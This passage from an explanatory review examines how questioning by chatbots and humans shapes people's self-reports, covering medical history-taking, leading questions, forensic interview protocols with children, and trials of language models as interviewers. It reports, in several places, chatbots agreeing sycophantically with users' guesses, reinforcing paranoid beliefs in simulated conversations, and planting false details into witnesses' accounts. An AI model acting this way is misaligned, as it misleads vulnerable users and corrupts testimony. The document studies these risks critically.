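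*DIAGLINK* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes DiagLink, a system whose chatbot takes a patient's history before it guesses at a diagnosis. The chatbot first asks about the main complaint and the present illness, then about the patient's past, personal and family history. It then lists possible diagnoses and asks questions chosen to tell them apart, stopping when three candidates remain or it reaches a limit on questions. Patients can correct the written history before they submit it, but they never see the candidate diagnoses, which only a doctor may discuss with them.

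This order gives patients a chance to describe the problem before any guess influences the questions, and considering several candidates makes it less likely that every question will suit just one of them. Hiding the list has limited benefit, because a patient asked five questions in a row about work stress can work out what the chatbot suspects. Zhou and colleagues report better experiences for patients, more efficient work for doctors and a moderate gain in diagnostic accuracy, but those results are for the whole system and don't isolate the effect of hiding the guesses.

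A chatbot for everyday conversation could follow the same order without the formal medical procedure. It would first ask the user who feels off to describe the feeling in their own words, then note at least two explanations that fit, and then ask a question that people would answer differently depending on which explanation was true. For burnout and depression, it might ask whether the user feels better after a week away from work.

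### When the user supplies the guess

The chatbot's first guess often comes from the user. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) collected about 11,000 real conversations in which people asked chatbots about health. They looked for leading questions about treatment, such as whether a particular drug would work for a condition, rather than which drug would be best. About 23% of the messages asking about treatment contained a leading question, as did about a third of the conversations that included a message about treatment.

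Many of these questions are harmless, since the drug the user names may be the right one. Two clinicians separately reviewed 75 of them. One judged that 26 asked about inappropriate treatments and the other judged that 28 did, but only 18 questions, or 24% of the 75, were on both lists. In one conversation, a parent wanted to carry out a procedure on their child at home. The chatbot said that only a professional should do it, but then explained how to do it. A language model identified the leading questions, and a human reviewer who checked 100 messages confirmed 88% of its labels.

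These were requests for treatment rather than self-reports, but a user can frame a self-report the same way. "Could this be burnout?" gives the chatbot a hypothesis before the user has described any symptoms. If the chatbot then asks four questions about burnout, the user will probably say yes to most of them, since they presumably thought of burnout because some of its symptoms seemed to fit. The chatbot may then say that it does sound like burnout, and sycophancy makes this more likely. The user hears this as a second opinion, although it is based on their own guess and their answers to questions about that guess.

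The chatbot shouldn't ignore the user's idea, which may be correct and may rest on things they haven't mentioned. It can ask, "What made you think of burnout?" and, later, "Is there anything about how you feel that doesn't fit?" With the second question, the chatbot can look for evidence against burnout without telling the user they are wrong.

### False beliefs that chatbot and user build together

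Over many conversations, a mistaken guess might become a belief. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. The paper argues that a chatbot inclined to agree will endorse a user's suspicion, which makes the user more certain, and that the chatbot then adapts to the certainty in the user's next messages. The paper uses "belief" for chatbots only as shorthand, without claiming that they believe anything.

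The researchers tested the idea with 300 short conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One copy played a user with some degree of paranoia who hadn't been invited to lunch with colleagues. The other played a chatbot with one of six personalities, which ranged from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Another copy rated how paranoid each message was. When one side's message was more paranoid, the other side's next message tended to be more paranoid too, even after the researchers accounted for how paranoid each side had been before.

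This shows that the model can drift in the way the argument predicts, but it is weak evidence about people because no human took part. The same model played both roles and did the rating, and some of the chatbot personalities had instructions to encourage paranoia. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that much of their proposal is speculative and that nobody knows how common the pattern is. They also cite press reports of delusions, violence and suicide linked to chatbots, and two of them have seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis or mania at UK clinics. These cases suggest the problem is real for some people, but they can't show how often the chatbot was a cause, since someone who is becoming unwell may also start using a chatbot more.

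Cheng and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy are better evidence that a chatbot's agreement makes real users more certain, but they dealt with ordinary quarrels rather than delusions. Researchers would still need to follow real users over weeks to find out whether small increases in certainty add up.

Clinicians who look for this pattern can also ask hypothesis-confirming questions. Dohnány and colleagues suggest asking patients whether they have been talking to friends and family less because of their relationship with a chatbot. That question already contains both the change and its cause. "Who have you talked to this week?" would be a more neutral opening.

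### Guesses about forgotten trauma

Some guesses are nearly impossible for a user to disprove. If a chatbot suggests that a user's trouble with sleep and trust might come from a forgotten childhood trauma, and the user says "I don't remember anything like that", the answer fits both the guess and a childhood without trauma, so it should not change the probability that the guess is right. Asking "Are there gaps in your memories of childhood?" does not help either, because almost everyone can truthfully answer yes.

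A chatbot's suggestion that a user has forgotten a trauma is concerning because it is hard to disprove and because some adults in the shopping-mall experiments came to describe invented events. The press reports that Dohnány and colleagues cite don't describe a chatbot making such a suggestion, and the experiments can't show how often one would produce a false memory of trauma. Even without creating a false memory, a mistaken suggestion could do serious harm if it led a user to suspect a parent.

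A chatbot can raise the subject without making that suggestion. If it asks, "Has anything happened to you that still troubles you?", the person can disclose an experience they remember or answer no. But if it asks, "Could you have blocked something out?", they have to speculate about an experience they don't remember, and no answer they give could count against the idea that it happened.

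## What changes when the interviewer is a machine

Leading questions, praise and one-sided guesses can distort a self-report whoever is asking. A human therapist could ask "Could you have blocked something out?" as easily as a chatbot could. But people may answer the same question differently depending on whether they think a person or a machine is asking it.

Suppose the user who feels off has been drinking most evenings since the job change. They may tell a chatbot about it sooner than they would tell a doctor, because a chatbot won't think less of them. But if the chatbot suggests that they drink to cope with anxiety, they may accept this more readily than if a friend had suggested it, because they assume the chatbot knows more about the subject. Their report would then be more complete about the drinking but less reliable about its cause.

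To separate the effect of who is asking from the effect of the questions, researchers have to keep the interviewer's behaviour the same and change only whether people believe it is a human or a machine. Comparing chatbots with human interviewers isn't enough, because a chatbot usually also asks faster, more often and in different words.

### Admitting more to a machine

In a 2014 experiment reported in *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues had adults talk to an animated character on a screen, which asked about their sleep and other possible symptoms. The researchers told some participants that a computer controlled the character, and others that a person in another room controlled it and could see and hear them. In both groups, either software or a hidden person might actually have been choosing the character's replies.

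People who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of being judged (an average score of 16.5, compared with 18.6). They also scored slightly lower on a questionnaire designed to detect people who present themselves too favourably (56.3 compared with 59.8). Whether a computer or a person was really in control made no detectable difference to either score. The paper gives the effect on fear of judgement as 0.75 standard deviations, but its averages and standard errors imply about half that.

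USC Today, the news site of the researchers' university, said people were more honest about their symptoms when they believed no human was observing. Gratch and colleagues are more cautious in their paper, acknowledging that they had only people's own reports of how inclined they felt to disclose. They also excluded participants who afterwards named the wrong operator. These and other exclusions reduced the sample from 239 to 154, and such exclusions can undo some of the balance that random assignment provides.

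The comparison may also have overstated the computer's advantage, because the alternative was a stranger watching from another room, which is less comfortable than talking to a familiar doctor. One participant complained about the observers, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

People may not need a computer to feel unobserved. In earlier research that Gratch and colleagues describe, people also answered more honestly when an interviewer asked questions aloud and they wrote their answers on a sheet that went into a sealed envelope. People also report more drinking and drug use on questionnaires they fill in alone than in face-to-face interviews. The important factor seems to be whether anyone is judging the answer as the person gives it.

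A chatbot that behaves more like a person might therefore lose some of this advantage. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a paper on AI voice interviewers, cites a study in which more conversational chatbots got people to disclose more but also made them slightly more likely to give socially desirable answers. Gratch and colleagues cite another study in which this tendency grew over time with an animated interviewer and shrank with a text-based one.

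Newer evidence shows that many people are comfortable with AI interviewers, though this doesn't mean they disclose more to them. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) describes two surveys by an AI telephone interviewer that included questions about personal finances, crime and violence. Most respondents said they were at least as comfortable discussing such topics with the AI as with a human, but nobody in the first survey and only six people in the second said they were more comfortable.

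Five of the 15 students in Zhang and colleagues' study said they felt more comfortable or more willing to share with the voice chatbot. One, who spoke English as a second language, liked that it never seemed confused. But another "didn't feel the need to delve deeper" into every answer. The researchers suggest that people find it easier to start disclosing to a machine but have less reason to elaborate. The user who feels off, for example, might admit to drinking most evenings but not say when it started. The researchers' suggestion is a hypothesis, because it comes from a few interviews and the students never discussed the same topic with a human interviewer.

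People may also be wrong to think that nobody will judge them. A doctor or a company's staff may read the transcript later, and removing names doesn't always hide who wrote it. *Disclose with Care* (2026), a paper on privacy in interview chatbots, cites research on using language models to re-identify people in interviews that an AI company had published. A chatbot should therefore say who can read the answers before it asks about anything sensitive, even if some people then say less.

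### Deferring to a machine

*Eyewitnesses Are Misled by Human but Not Robot Interviewers* (Bethel, Eakin and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which 101 people saw slides of a theft and were then interviewed by either a person or a small humanoid robot. Some of the interviews included misleading information. People who heard it from the human scored 0.83 standard deviations lower on a later memory test than those who had heard nothing misleading, but there was no detectable difference when it came from the robot. The study therefore found no sign that false details are more persuasive coming from a machine, as they should be if people defer to machines.

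Mississippi State University's *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* (2013) reports that the human and robot interviewers used identical scripts, and that the researchers told the humans to be as robotic as possible. A hidden person operated the robot, so its apparent identity mattered more than any intelligence of its own. A researcher at another university suggests that people know how to read another person's behaviour but not a robot's, so they miss the cues that would normally influence them.

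Each group had only about 24 people, and finding a significant result for the human but not for the robot doesn't prove that the two differ. The participants had also played a trivia game with the robot and may not have seen it as an authority on the theft. People who ask a chatbot about their health every week may trust it much more.

The robbery experiment by Chan and colleagues shows that a machine can mislead witnesses, but it had no human interviewer for comparison. The chatbot that commented on answers and sometimes appealed to records misled witnesses more than the online form did, while the scripted chatbot wasn't reliably worse than the form. Deference may therefore depend more on how much witnesses think a machine knows than on its being a machine.

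A chatbot asking about someone's mornings has no records of them to cite. It can provide a good deal of general information about anxiety, which a user may reasonably trust. But the user may also trust it to judge whether they are anxious, even though they have far more evidence about that than the chatbot does. The chatbot can reduce this risk by separating general information from judgments about the user, for example by saying, "Dread in the mornings can be part of anxiety, but I can't tell whether it is for you."

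### The same interview guide, with a human or an AI

Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, compared human and AI interviewers more directly, in interviews with 41 university students. The students described a time when they got help with their studies and a time when they needed help but didn't ask for it. They all typed in the same chat window and knew from the start whether the interviewer was an AI or one of two trained but non-expert humans in the next room. All the interviewers followed the same guide and instructions, which included asking one question at a time and avoiding leading questions. The table shows averages per interview unless otherwise noted.

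| Measure | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Median duration | 28.3 minutes | 28.9 minutes |
| Questions answered | 14 | 31 |
| Total text from the student | 1,968 characters | 3,244 characters |
| Text per answer | 150 characters | 112 characters |
| Time taken to produce a question | 39 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Specificity of answers, from 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Students who skipped any question | 0 of 21 | 5 of 20 |

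The AI collected 65% more text in about the same time, mainly because it asked more than twice as many questions. This difference is partly a result of the study's design. The human interviewers needed 39 seconds to read each answer and type the next question, a delay that would largely disappear in a spoken interview. The researchers also set how many follow-up questions the AI could ask, and seven of its 20 interviews reached the maximum of 44 questions.

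Answers to the AI were shorter and less specific on average, meaning they contained less concrete detail, but both differences could have been due to chance. The results are still compatible with answers to humans being about 0.7 points more specific on the five-point scale, or more than 0.9 if the first day is left out. The AI malfunctioned that day, and Guven and colleagues discarded its four interviews but kept the four by humans, which happened to contain short, vague answers. The two people who rated specificity also agreed only moderately.

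Five students used the skip button, 22 times in total, and all five were talking to the AI. Guven and colleagues suggest that refusing a machine may feel less rude, that the students may have treated the AI interview more like a survey, or that its many follow-up questions may have become repetitive. Five people are too few to decide between these explanations.

A skipped question can be better than a forced answer. Someone who doesn't want to say why they avoided asking for help might invent a respectable reason if they feel obliged to answer, whereas a skip leaves a visible gap. But if they skipped because they were tired of the questions, the chatbot should have moved on sooner. To find out why they skipped, it could ask whether they would rather leave the subject or come back to it later.

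The experiment can't separate the effect of who asked from the effect of how they asked. The AI differed from the humans in its speed, its follow-up questions and what the students knew about it. Telling half the students in each group that they had the other kind of interviewer would have helped separate these effects, as it did for the animated character, though it would have meant deceiving those students.

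The AI was also a small language model, with 7 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training). A larger model might ask better follow-up questions, or it might interpret the answers more and so suggest more to the person. Guven and colleagues did not check whether the students' accounts were accurate, so their results show that an AI interviewer can get people to write more, but not that what they write is more accurate.

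### When a company's AI asks about AI

Students describing a study problem have little reason to flatter the interviewer. People may feel more pressure to do so when a chatbot asks them about chatbots, especially if its maker will read the answers. Anthropic (2025) developed a version of its chatbot Claude, called Anthropic Interviewer, to ask people about AI. The company first tested it on 1,250 professionals recruited through crowdworking platforms, including 125 scientists and 125 people in creative work.

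The researchers gave Claude their goals, some hypotheses about each group and advice on good interviewing. Claude drafted a plan, which the researchers reviewed and edited. Claude then interviewed each person by text for 10 to 15 minutes, adapting its questions to their answers, and later helped to analyse the transcripts. An interviewer that has been given hypotheses may ask questions that tend to confirm them, but Anthropic released the transcripts, so other researchers can check for such questions.

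Nearly all participants (97.6%) rated their satisfaction with the interview at 5 or more out of 7. That suggests the interviews were pleasant, but it is little evidence that the answers were accurate. Anthropic acknowledges that people who know an AI is asking about their use of AI may answer differently, and that text doesn't convey tone of voice or facial expression.

It also compared the answers with records of how people use Claude. In the interviews, 65% of participants described AI mainly as a collaborator and 35% as something that did tasks for them. In the Claude conversations, the split was 47% to 49%. Participants may have wanted to sound more involved in their work than they were. But the gap doesn't measure how inaccurate their answers were, because the interview figures are percentages of people and the conversation figures are percentages of tasks. The two sets of data also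 came from different people, and some may have edited Claude's work after the chat ended.

In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to join a much larger study. The resulting report, *What 81,000 people want from AI*, covers interviews with 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages. The interviewer asked a fixed set of main questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers. Claude then sorted the answers into categories and picked out quotations, and people checked the quotations for identifying details before publication.

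One of the main questions was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" This prompts people to imagine benefits, so someone who wants less AI in their life has to reject the premise to say so. The interviewer then asked, "Has AI ever taken a step towards that vision for you?" Of those asked, 81% said yes, but even slight progress counts as "a step", and it is easy to say yes. Descriptions of what AI had done for them are better evidence than the "yes" alone.

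The follow-up questions may also have changed what people said they wanted. Many began by talking about being more productive, but when the interviewer asked what hope lay behind this, some talked about spending time with their families. Anthropic treats the later answer as the real desire. It may be, but the question implies that there is a deeper hope, and spending time with family is a more admirable answer than getting through email faster.

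The interviewer asked about people's hopes first, then whether AI could develop in ways that went against their vision or values. Anthropic warns that this order may have made people dwell on the positive and on tensions between their hopes and fears. But it also notes that the link between a hope and its matching fear varied widely, and argues that an effect of the interview's structure should have been roughly uniform. The order could still have had uneven effects, because some hopes bring a matching fear to mind more readily than others. For example, someone who has just praised AI for emotional support can easily think of becoming dependent on it. The argument also doesn't address whether the interview made people sound more positive overall.

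### Pressure to please a product that asks about itself

In a 1994 experiment, people rated a computer that had tutored them more favourably when it asked for the rating itself (5.6) than when an identical computer in another room asked (4.5). The result suggested that people are polite to computers, but only 20 people took part in these two conditions. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people and found an average of 5.7 in both conditions.

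Heyselaar suggests that people may treat a machine socially only while that kind of technology is new. Alternatively, her participants may have assumed the two computers were connected and been polite to both. The result is also hard to apply to Claude, because the desktop computer never called itself "I" or used language that suggested feelings. One of the students in Zhang and colleagues' study found the voice chatbot awkward because "you're not a you", but still thanked it.

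Claude users may also have wanted to please the company, or have already liked the product, either of which would produce positive answers even without politeness. To separate these explanations, Anthropic could randomly assign some users to answer the same questions from an interviewer with no apparent connection to the company. A larger sample would reduce random error but not any bias from the questions or the setting, so even 80,000 interviews could overstate how positive people's experiences were.

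Some qualitative researchers, who study how people understand their experiences, argue more basically that an AI interviewer produces data without the human understanding that good interviews depend on (Cotter, De and Kumar, 2026, *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions*). Human researchers can explain how their background affects what they notice, and can reconsider their assumptions during a study. They may also have had some of the same experiences as the people they interview. Someone who grew up poor, for example, may talk more openly about debt to an interviewer who did too.

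This objection is stronger for a long interview about poverty, where shared experience may matter a great deal, than for a ten-minute conversation about chatbots. A shared background can also lead an interviewer to assume they know what the other person means. Cotter and colleagues make a stronger point when they say that lacking a personal perspective doesn't make an AI neutral. In this case, the interviewer came from the company whose product it was asking about.

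They also criticise Anthropic for not publishing the instructions or hypotheses behind the follow-up questions in the larger study. This omission matters particularly for self-reports, because a follow-up can introduce an idea that later appears as the person's own. For example, a published quotation about wanting more time with family is hard to interpret without the question that came before it.

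The interviews can still show the range of people's hopes and fears, including some a researcher might not have listed. The criticisms are probably more trustworthy than the praise, since people offered them to the company's own product. About 27% worried that AI was unreliable, and 11% that it was too agreeable. One American said Claude had reinforced a mistaken view of their family. These percentages describe people who already used Claude and chose to take part, so they can't be applied to the general public.

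Comparisons between groups can also be useful, because everyone answered the same main questions. Educators were at least two and a half times as likely as the average participant to say they had personally seen AI weaken people's thinking, which is a good reason to investigate further in schools. Comparisons between regions need more caution. In sub-Saharan Africa, 18% of participants expressed no concerns about AI, compared with 8% in North America, but the gap could reflect differences in translation or in how polite people felt they should be, as well as in their views of AI.

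## Forensic interview protocols and their trials with language models

The questions that police officers and social workers ask children can shape the answers, a problem that predates chatbots. A child who may have been abused tends to assume that the adult already knows the answers. By 2000, researchers at the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development had written the NICHD protocol for interviewing these children. It fixes the order of the conversation and supplies much of the wording, which gives the interviewer fewer chances to introduce ideas into the child's account.

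### Ground rules, rapport and practice

The standard interview begins with ground rules. The interviewer asks the child to say "I don't know" rather than guess, to speak up if a question makes no sense, and to correct any mistakes. She also explains that she wasn't there and doesn't know what happened. Teachers and parents often ask children things they already know, so without these rules a child may treat the interview as a test in which every question needs an answer.

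According to Department of Justice Canada's *Child forensic interviewing*, children are more likely to remember an interview rule if they practise it first, for example by answering "What's my dog's name?" about a dog they have never met. The evidence on whether the rules help is mixed, and children rarely used them in the staged-event study by Brown and colleagues.

The interviewer then builds rapport by chatting about the child's life and interests. Ground rules tell children how to answer, while rapport works more indirectly by making them comfortable and willing to talk (Dianiska, Simpson and Quas, 2024). *Forensic Interview Techniques in Child Sexual Abuse Cases* describes a revised protocol in which interviewers build rapport before giving the ground rules and keep offering support until the end. The original suited children who were already willing to talk, and the revision is meant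 to help reluctant children too.

Researchers know little about how to build rapport, and *Developing Rapport with Children in Forensic Interviews* (2015), a systematic review of experiments, calls the evidence weak even on how to define it. The strongest field result that Department of Justice Canada describes comes from 426 children aged 4 to 13 whose allegations of abuse were backed by independent evidence. Those who had the revised interview were significantly more likely to disclose the abuse to the interviewer. But since nearly all of these children had presumably been abused, the comparison couldn't show whether support also encourages false allegations. Other research suggests that support is unlikely to encourage them if the interviewer gives the same support whatever the child says.

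In the last preparatory stage, the child practises by describing something harmless, such as a recent birthday party, in response to the same kind of open invitations the interviewer will use later. This teaches children to do most of the talking and to describe one occasion instead of what usually happens. Guidelines suggest three to seven minutes of practice, but in one experiment two minutes improved 6- to 10-year-olds' reports of a magic show. Practice seems to help interviewers as well, because afterwards they ask fewer questions and a larger share of them are open.

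### Open invitations first, closed questions last

The interviewer next asks about the reason for the interview without naming it. "Tell me what you came to talk to me about today" brings out relevant details sooner than a similar request with "why". In real interviews, openings such as "Do you know why you're here?" were the least productive, perhaps because a child can simply say yes.

Once the child has mentioned something, such as "the thing at after-school club", the interviewer asks for the whole story from the beginning and prompts for more with "What happened next?" The interviewer then uses the child's own words in cued invitations, such as "You said he got angry. Tell me what happened when he got angry." To answer, the child has to search their memory and choose what to report, which leaves less room for the interviewer's assumptions. Children tend to say more about actions than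 about people or objects, so "Tell me what happened with the man" works better than "Tell me about the man".

Interviewers can also learn more by pausing after an answer. In a laboratory study of 105 children aged 4 to 8, interviewers waited up to ten seconds after an answer before asking anything else, and 90% of the children volunteered something new during the silence. Children need time to search their memories, and an abused child may also be thinking about what will happen if they tell.

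Interviewers ask wh-questions next, to get details that the investigation needs but the child has left out. These questions also require recall, but experts disagree about how safe they are, because a child who knows the likely answers can guess. For instance, most children could make up a colour for a man's car, but fewer could make up a model.

Closed questions come last because a child can answer them just by picking an option. Three- to five-year-olds tend to pick the last option they hear. Adding "or something else?" helps only a little. When both named options were wrong, preschool children in experiments chose "something else" only about a third of the time, no more often than chance. Those who did choose it gave the right detail only about half the time. At those rates, about one child in six would give the correct answer.

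After each closed question, the interviewer returns to an open invitation. If a child answers "Were you inside or outside?" with "Outside", the interviewer might say, "You said you were outside. Tell me what happened there." A child who was outside can often add details that weren't in the question, though such details don't prove the answer true, as the shopping-mall experiments showed. This also keeps the interviewer from asking one closed question after another.

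### Preschool children and lapses by trained interviewers

*Children's Elaboration of Forensically Relevant Information in Response to Invitations* (Johnson, Grung and colleagues, 2025) analysed 256 Norwegian police interviews with children aged 2 to 6, all from cases that had gone to prosecution. When a child responded to an invitation with relevant information, the researchers noted what the interviewer said next and how often the child then added something relevant.

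| What the interviewer said next | How often the child added relevant information |
|---|---|
| Another cued invitation | 93% |
| Wh-question | 70% |
| Brief encouragement, such as "OK" or "uh-huh" | 68% |
| Suggestive question | 29% |
| Closed question | 26% |

The figure for cued invitations comes from only 33 cases. Interviewers may have turned to closed questions when a child was running out of things to say, which would make those questions look worse than they are. Because the interviews concerned real allegations, Johnson and colleagues couldn't check whether what the children added was true.

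Children this young can often give relevant answers to open invitations, although many practitioners believe they can't. In the Norwegian interviews, about 70% of the responses to broad invitations like "Tell me what happened" contained relevant information, as did 83% of the responses to cued ones, a difference that could have been due to chance. The practitioners' belief has some basis, since preschoolers give shorter answers and have trouble putting events in order. In an earlier study of 299 preschoolers that Johnson and colleagues cite, children aged 3 and 4 were slightly more informative when they answered specific wh-questions, while those aged 5 and over did better with open prompts. For the youngest children, Department of Justice Canada describes a compromise in which the interviewer asks a concrete question ("Where did you go first?") and builds an invitation on the answer ("Tell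 me what happened at the toy store").

The Norwegian interviewers had all trained in a national method that, like the NICHD protocol, puts open questions first. Yet only 2.7% of their 39,483 prompts to children about the alleged abuse were invitations of either kind, and 87.5% of the interviews included no broad invitation. In the rest, the first broad invitation came on average around the 123rd exchange. Invitations tended to work less well the later they came.

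Johnson and colleagues suggest that police need specific facts, such as who did what and when, and don't trust open questions to produce them. Habit probably matters too, because adults routinely ask children closed questions. *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that knowing the guidelines isn't enough to change how people ask questions. Practice with extensive feedback helps, but the improvement can fade quickly when the feedback stops. This is one reason researchers have turned to language models, which don't tire or lose their training between interviews.

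### The cognitive interview

The cognitive interview that police use is meant mainly for cooperative adult witnesses. The psychologists Edward Geiselman and Ronald Fisher developed it in the 1980s around four memory techniques.

In context reinstatement, the interviewer asks witnesses to picture where the event happened and recall what they heard and how they felt. Details present when a memory formed can act as cues for retrieving it. The interviewer also asks witnesses to report everything, including fragments and things that seem trivial, because they don't know what the police need and one small detail may bring back another.

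In the third technique, a witness who has told the story forwards tells it again from the end, or starts from the moment they remember best. People telling a story forwards can easily fill a gap with whatever usually happens next, which is harder to do backwards. In the fourth, the witness describes what somebody else at the scene would have seen. This may bring up new details, but it comes close to asking the witness to guess.

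The witness is supposed to stay in control throughout the interview, talking without interruption, and any questions should follow the order of the witness's account. Interviewers find this hard. *Protecting victim and witness statement* (Minhas, Elphick and Shaw, 2021) cites research in which interviewers waited only two to ten seconds on average before interrupting.

The cognitive interview helps people remember more. An early meta-analysis of 42 studies and nearly 2,500 interviewees found that it increased the number of correct details by 0.87 standard deviations, a large effect, and the number of incorrect details by 0.28. *The Cognitive Interview* (Memon, Meissner and Fraser, 2010) added later studies and found the same pattern, and older adults appeared to benefit more than younger ones.

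In the early meta-analysis, 85% of the details that people reported in cognitive interviews were correct, compared with 82% in standard ones. Cognitive interviews can still produce more errors, because people say more in them. A witness who gives 40 details at 82% accuracy gets about 7 wrong, while one who gives 60 at 85% gets 9 wrong.

When witnesses hear "tell me everything, even if you only half remember it", some of the additional details they give may be ones they would normally have left out as too uncertain. *Self-Administered Interview Meta-Analysis* (2020), which covers a written version of the method, attributes the rise in both correct and incorrect details to this lower threshold for reporting. A record of someone's symptoms should therefore show which details the person was unsure of.

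### Language models questioning children

Sun and colleagues showed 78 children aged 6 to 8 a short film in which a man and a child talked and took photographs. ChatGPT then questioned about half of the children over a video link, while an assistant read its questions aloud and typed in the answers. Untrained university students questioned the others. ChatGPT and the students had nearly identical instructions to ask one question at a time and always try to make it open. The instructions didn't include the NICHD protocol or anything like it.

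| | ChatGPT | Untrained students |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per interview | 11 | 23 |
| Closed questions | 63% | 58% |
| Wh-questions | 29% | 21% |
| Open questions | 1 of 435 | 27 of 872 |
| Different correct details per interview | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| False details per interview | 2.05 | 3.45 |

The instruction to ask open questions had almost no effect on ChatGPT. With less than half as many questions as the students, it obtained about as many different correct details and fewer false ones. But its questions were no less likely than the students' to produce a false detail, so it may have collected fewer only because it asked fewer questions. Stopping early also raises the number of correct details per question, because the first questions elicit whatever is easiest to remember. In both groups, the children reported only about a tenth of the details in the film.

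The researchers knew what was in the film, so this experiment also shows how accuracy varied by type of question. Open and wh-questions drew an average of 1.58 correct details each, compared with 0.97 for all other questions. They also drew slightly more incorrect details, 0.18 compared with 0.12, so the share of details that were wrong was about the same, at 10% and 11%. On this evidence, open and wh-questions got children to say more, but the details were not much more accurate. Nearly all of these questions were wh-questions, however, so the result provides little evidence about open invitations.

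In *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing*, Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave a newer model, GPT-4, the harder task of interviewing 16 computer-generated children about possible abuse. Each simulated child had nine correct details to disclose and revealed them more readily in response to recommended questions, which included open invitations and wh-questions. About 33% of GPT-4's questions were recommended ones, compared with 44% for both students and professionals who had received no feedback on their questioning, and 71% for professionals who had. GPT-4 drew out an average of 1.6 correct details, compared with 5.4 for the professionals with feedback, though it also drew out very few wrong ones.

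GPT-4 tended to let the child lead the conversation. When one simulated child changed the subject to anime, GPT-4 asked which anime and was soon discussing the penguins in *Madagascar*. When another said "I don't know", it replied that the child didn't have to talk, then changed the subject or ended the interview. In a child abuse investigation, dropping a painful subject like this could mean missing the abuse, even though it would often be considerate in an ordinary chat.

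GPT-4 did much better on a written task. Järvilehto and colleagues gave it 100 excerpts from investigative interviews and asked it to write the next question. When GPT-4 received the same instructions as human participants, 10% of its questions were invitations. The researchers then wrote new instructions with less explanation of the question types and more examples of good and bad questions. With these, the share of invitations rose to 68%, and the share of closed yes-or-no questions fell from 33% to 4%.

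Psychologists doing the same task wrote invitations only 5% of the time, but they never saw the improved instructions, so their results can't be fairly compared with GPT-4's. The analysis also left out suggestive questions. Together, the two tasks show that a developer who tests a chatbot's questions only on written excerpts could badly overestimate how it will perform with a reluctant person.

*Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children*, a 2026 follow-up, separates rapport from questioning. In the first of its two experiments, a language model or a human supplied the rapport-building questions, and then all the children answered the same standard questions about a staged event. Children talked more and later recalled the event more accurately when the model had supplied the rapport questions, although they liked the interviewers equally well.

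In the second experiment, the rapport stage was the same for everyone, and the interviewers made up their own questions about the event. The model asked fewer questions than trained human interviewers and used fewer open prompts. Each of its questions brought out more correct details but also led to more errors about central details, such as who did something. Those errors are the most serious in an investigation.

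In these experiments, the model was better at putting children at ease than at asking them about the event. It built rapport before asking what they had seen, so at that stage there were no answers about the event for it to endorse. The models in the two 2025 papers are several generations old, and current ones may keep to a subject and follow a protocol much better. None of these trials gave a model the full NICHD wording and compared it with trained interviewers in a live conversation, which would be the most informative test.

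### Chatbots that interview adult witnesses

Minhas and colleagues built a chatbot based on the cognitive interview, with ground rules such as "never guess". It used context reinstatement and asked people to report everything, but did not ask them to change perspective. It had only a greeting in place of a rapport stage. Its older language technology picked keywords out of a person's account and used them to ask relevant follow-up questions.

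The researchers showed 127 adults a video in which a man presses a woman for a date and hints that he could help her get promoted. The participants then described it using the full chatbot, a simpler chatbot that couldn't adapt its follow-ups, a questionnaire, or a single open question. The full chatbot obtained the most accurate information. The simpler one also used the cognitive interview, so a likely reason for the full chatbot's advantage is that it based its follow-ups on people's own words, a technique that also helps in interviews with children, where it is called a cued invitation.

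This result may be biased, as Minhas and colleagues acknowledge, because the company All Turtles paid for both the chatbot and the research. They also excluded 33 people, some for misunderstanding the task and others for answering the first question with only one sentence. If one of the tools discouraged people from writing, these exclusions would have hidden it. A cooperative format also does not by itself protect against misinformation, since Chan and colleagues used a police chatbot to plant false details about a robbery.

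A chatbot can also take a short first account and leave the full interview to a person. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, tested this with 90 adults. Ten minutes after witnessing a mock event, a third answered brief questions from a chatbot called ChatCharlie, a third answered similar questions from a person, and the rest gave no account. A week later, a person interviewed everyone in detail.

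People who had talked to ChatCharlie then recalled an average of 57 correct details, compared with 52 for those who had talked to a person and 38 for those who had given no account. The three groups' accuracy was 89%, 90% and 85%. The difference between the chatbot and the person could have been due to chance, so the benefit seems to come from recalling the event early, which helps stabilise the memory. The effect on invented details is less clear, because the paper's text reports fewer of them after either kind of early account, but its table shows the most among people who had first talked to a person.

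ChatCharlie's questions were brief and followed police guidance, and Dando and Adam don't propose it as a replacement for skilled interviewers. If a chatbot put a false detail into someone's first account, recalling that account might stabilise the false detail too, although the experiment didn't test this.

An interviewer's appearance can also affect how much adults report. In *Look into my eyes*, witnesses who talked to an avatar without a face gave an average of 26.7 correct details, against 22.9 for those who talked to a human-looking one. They also gave more incorrect details (3.2 against 2.4), so the share that was wrong hardly changed. Telling witnesses that a computer or a human controlled the avatar made no difference to the number of correct details. The faceless avatar, like the cognitive interview, seems to have made people more willing to mention things they weren't sure of.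 A plain chat window might have a similar effect, which would be useful as long as the chatbot doesn't treat the uncertain details as established.

### What carries over to adults talking about their lives

The order of questions is the part of the interview protocols that carries over best to chatbots. With a user who feels off, a chatbot can start with "Tell me what's been happening." If the user mentions dreading mornings, it can continue, "You said you dread mornings. Tell me about this morning." It can then ask what time the user woke up and, if it still needs to know, whether they slept through the night. If the user says no, it would return to an open invitation, such as "Tell me about the night."

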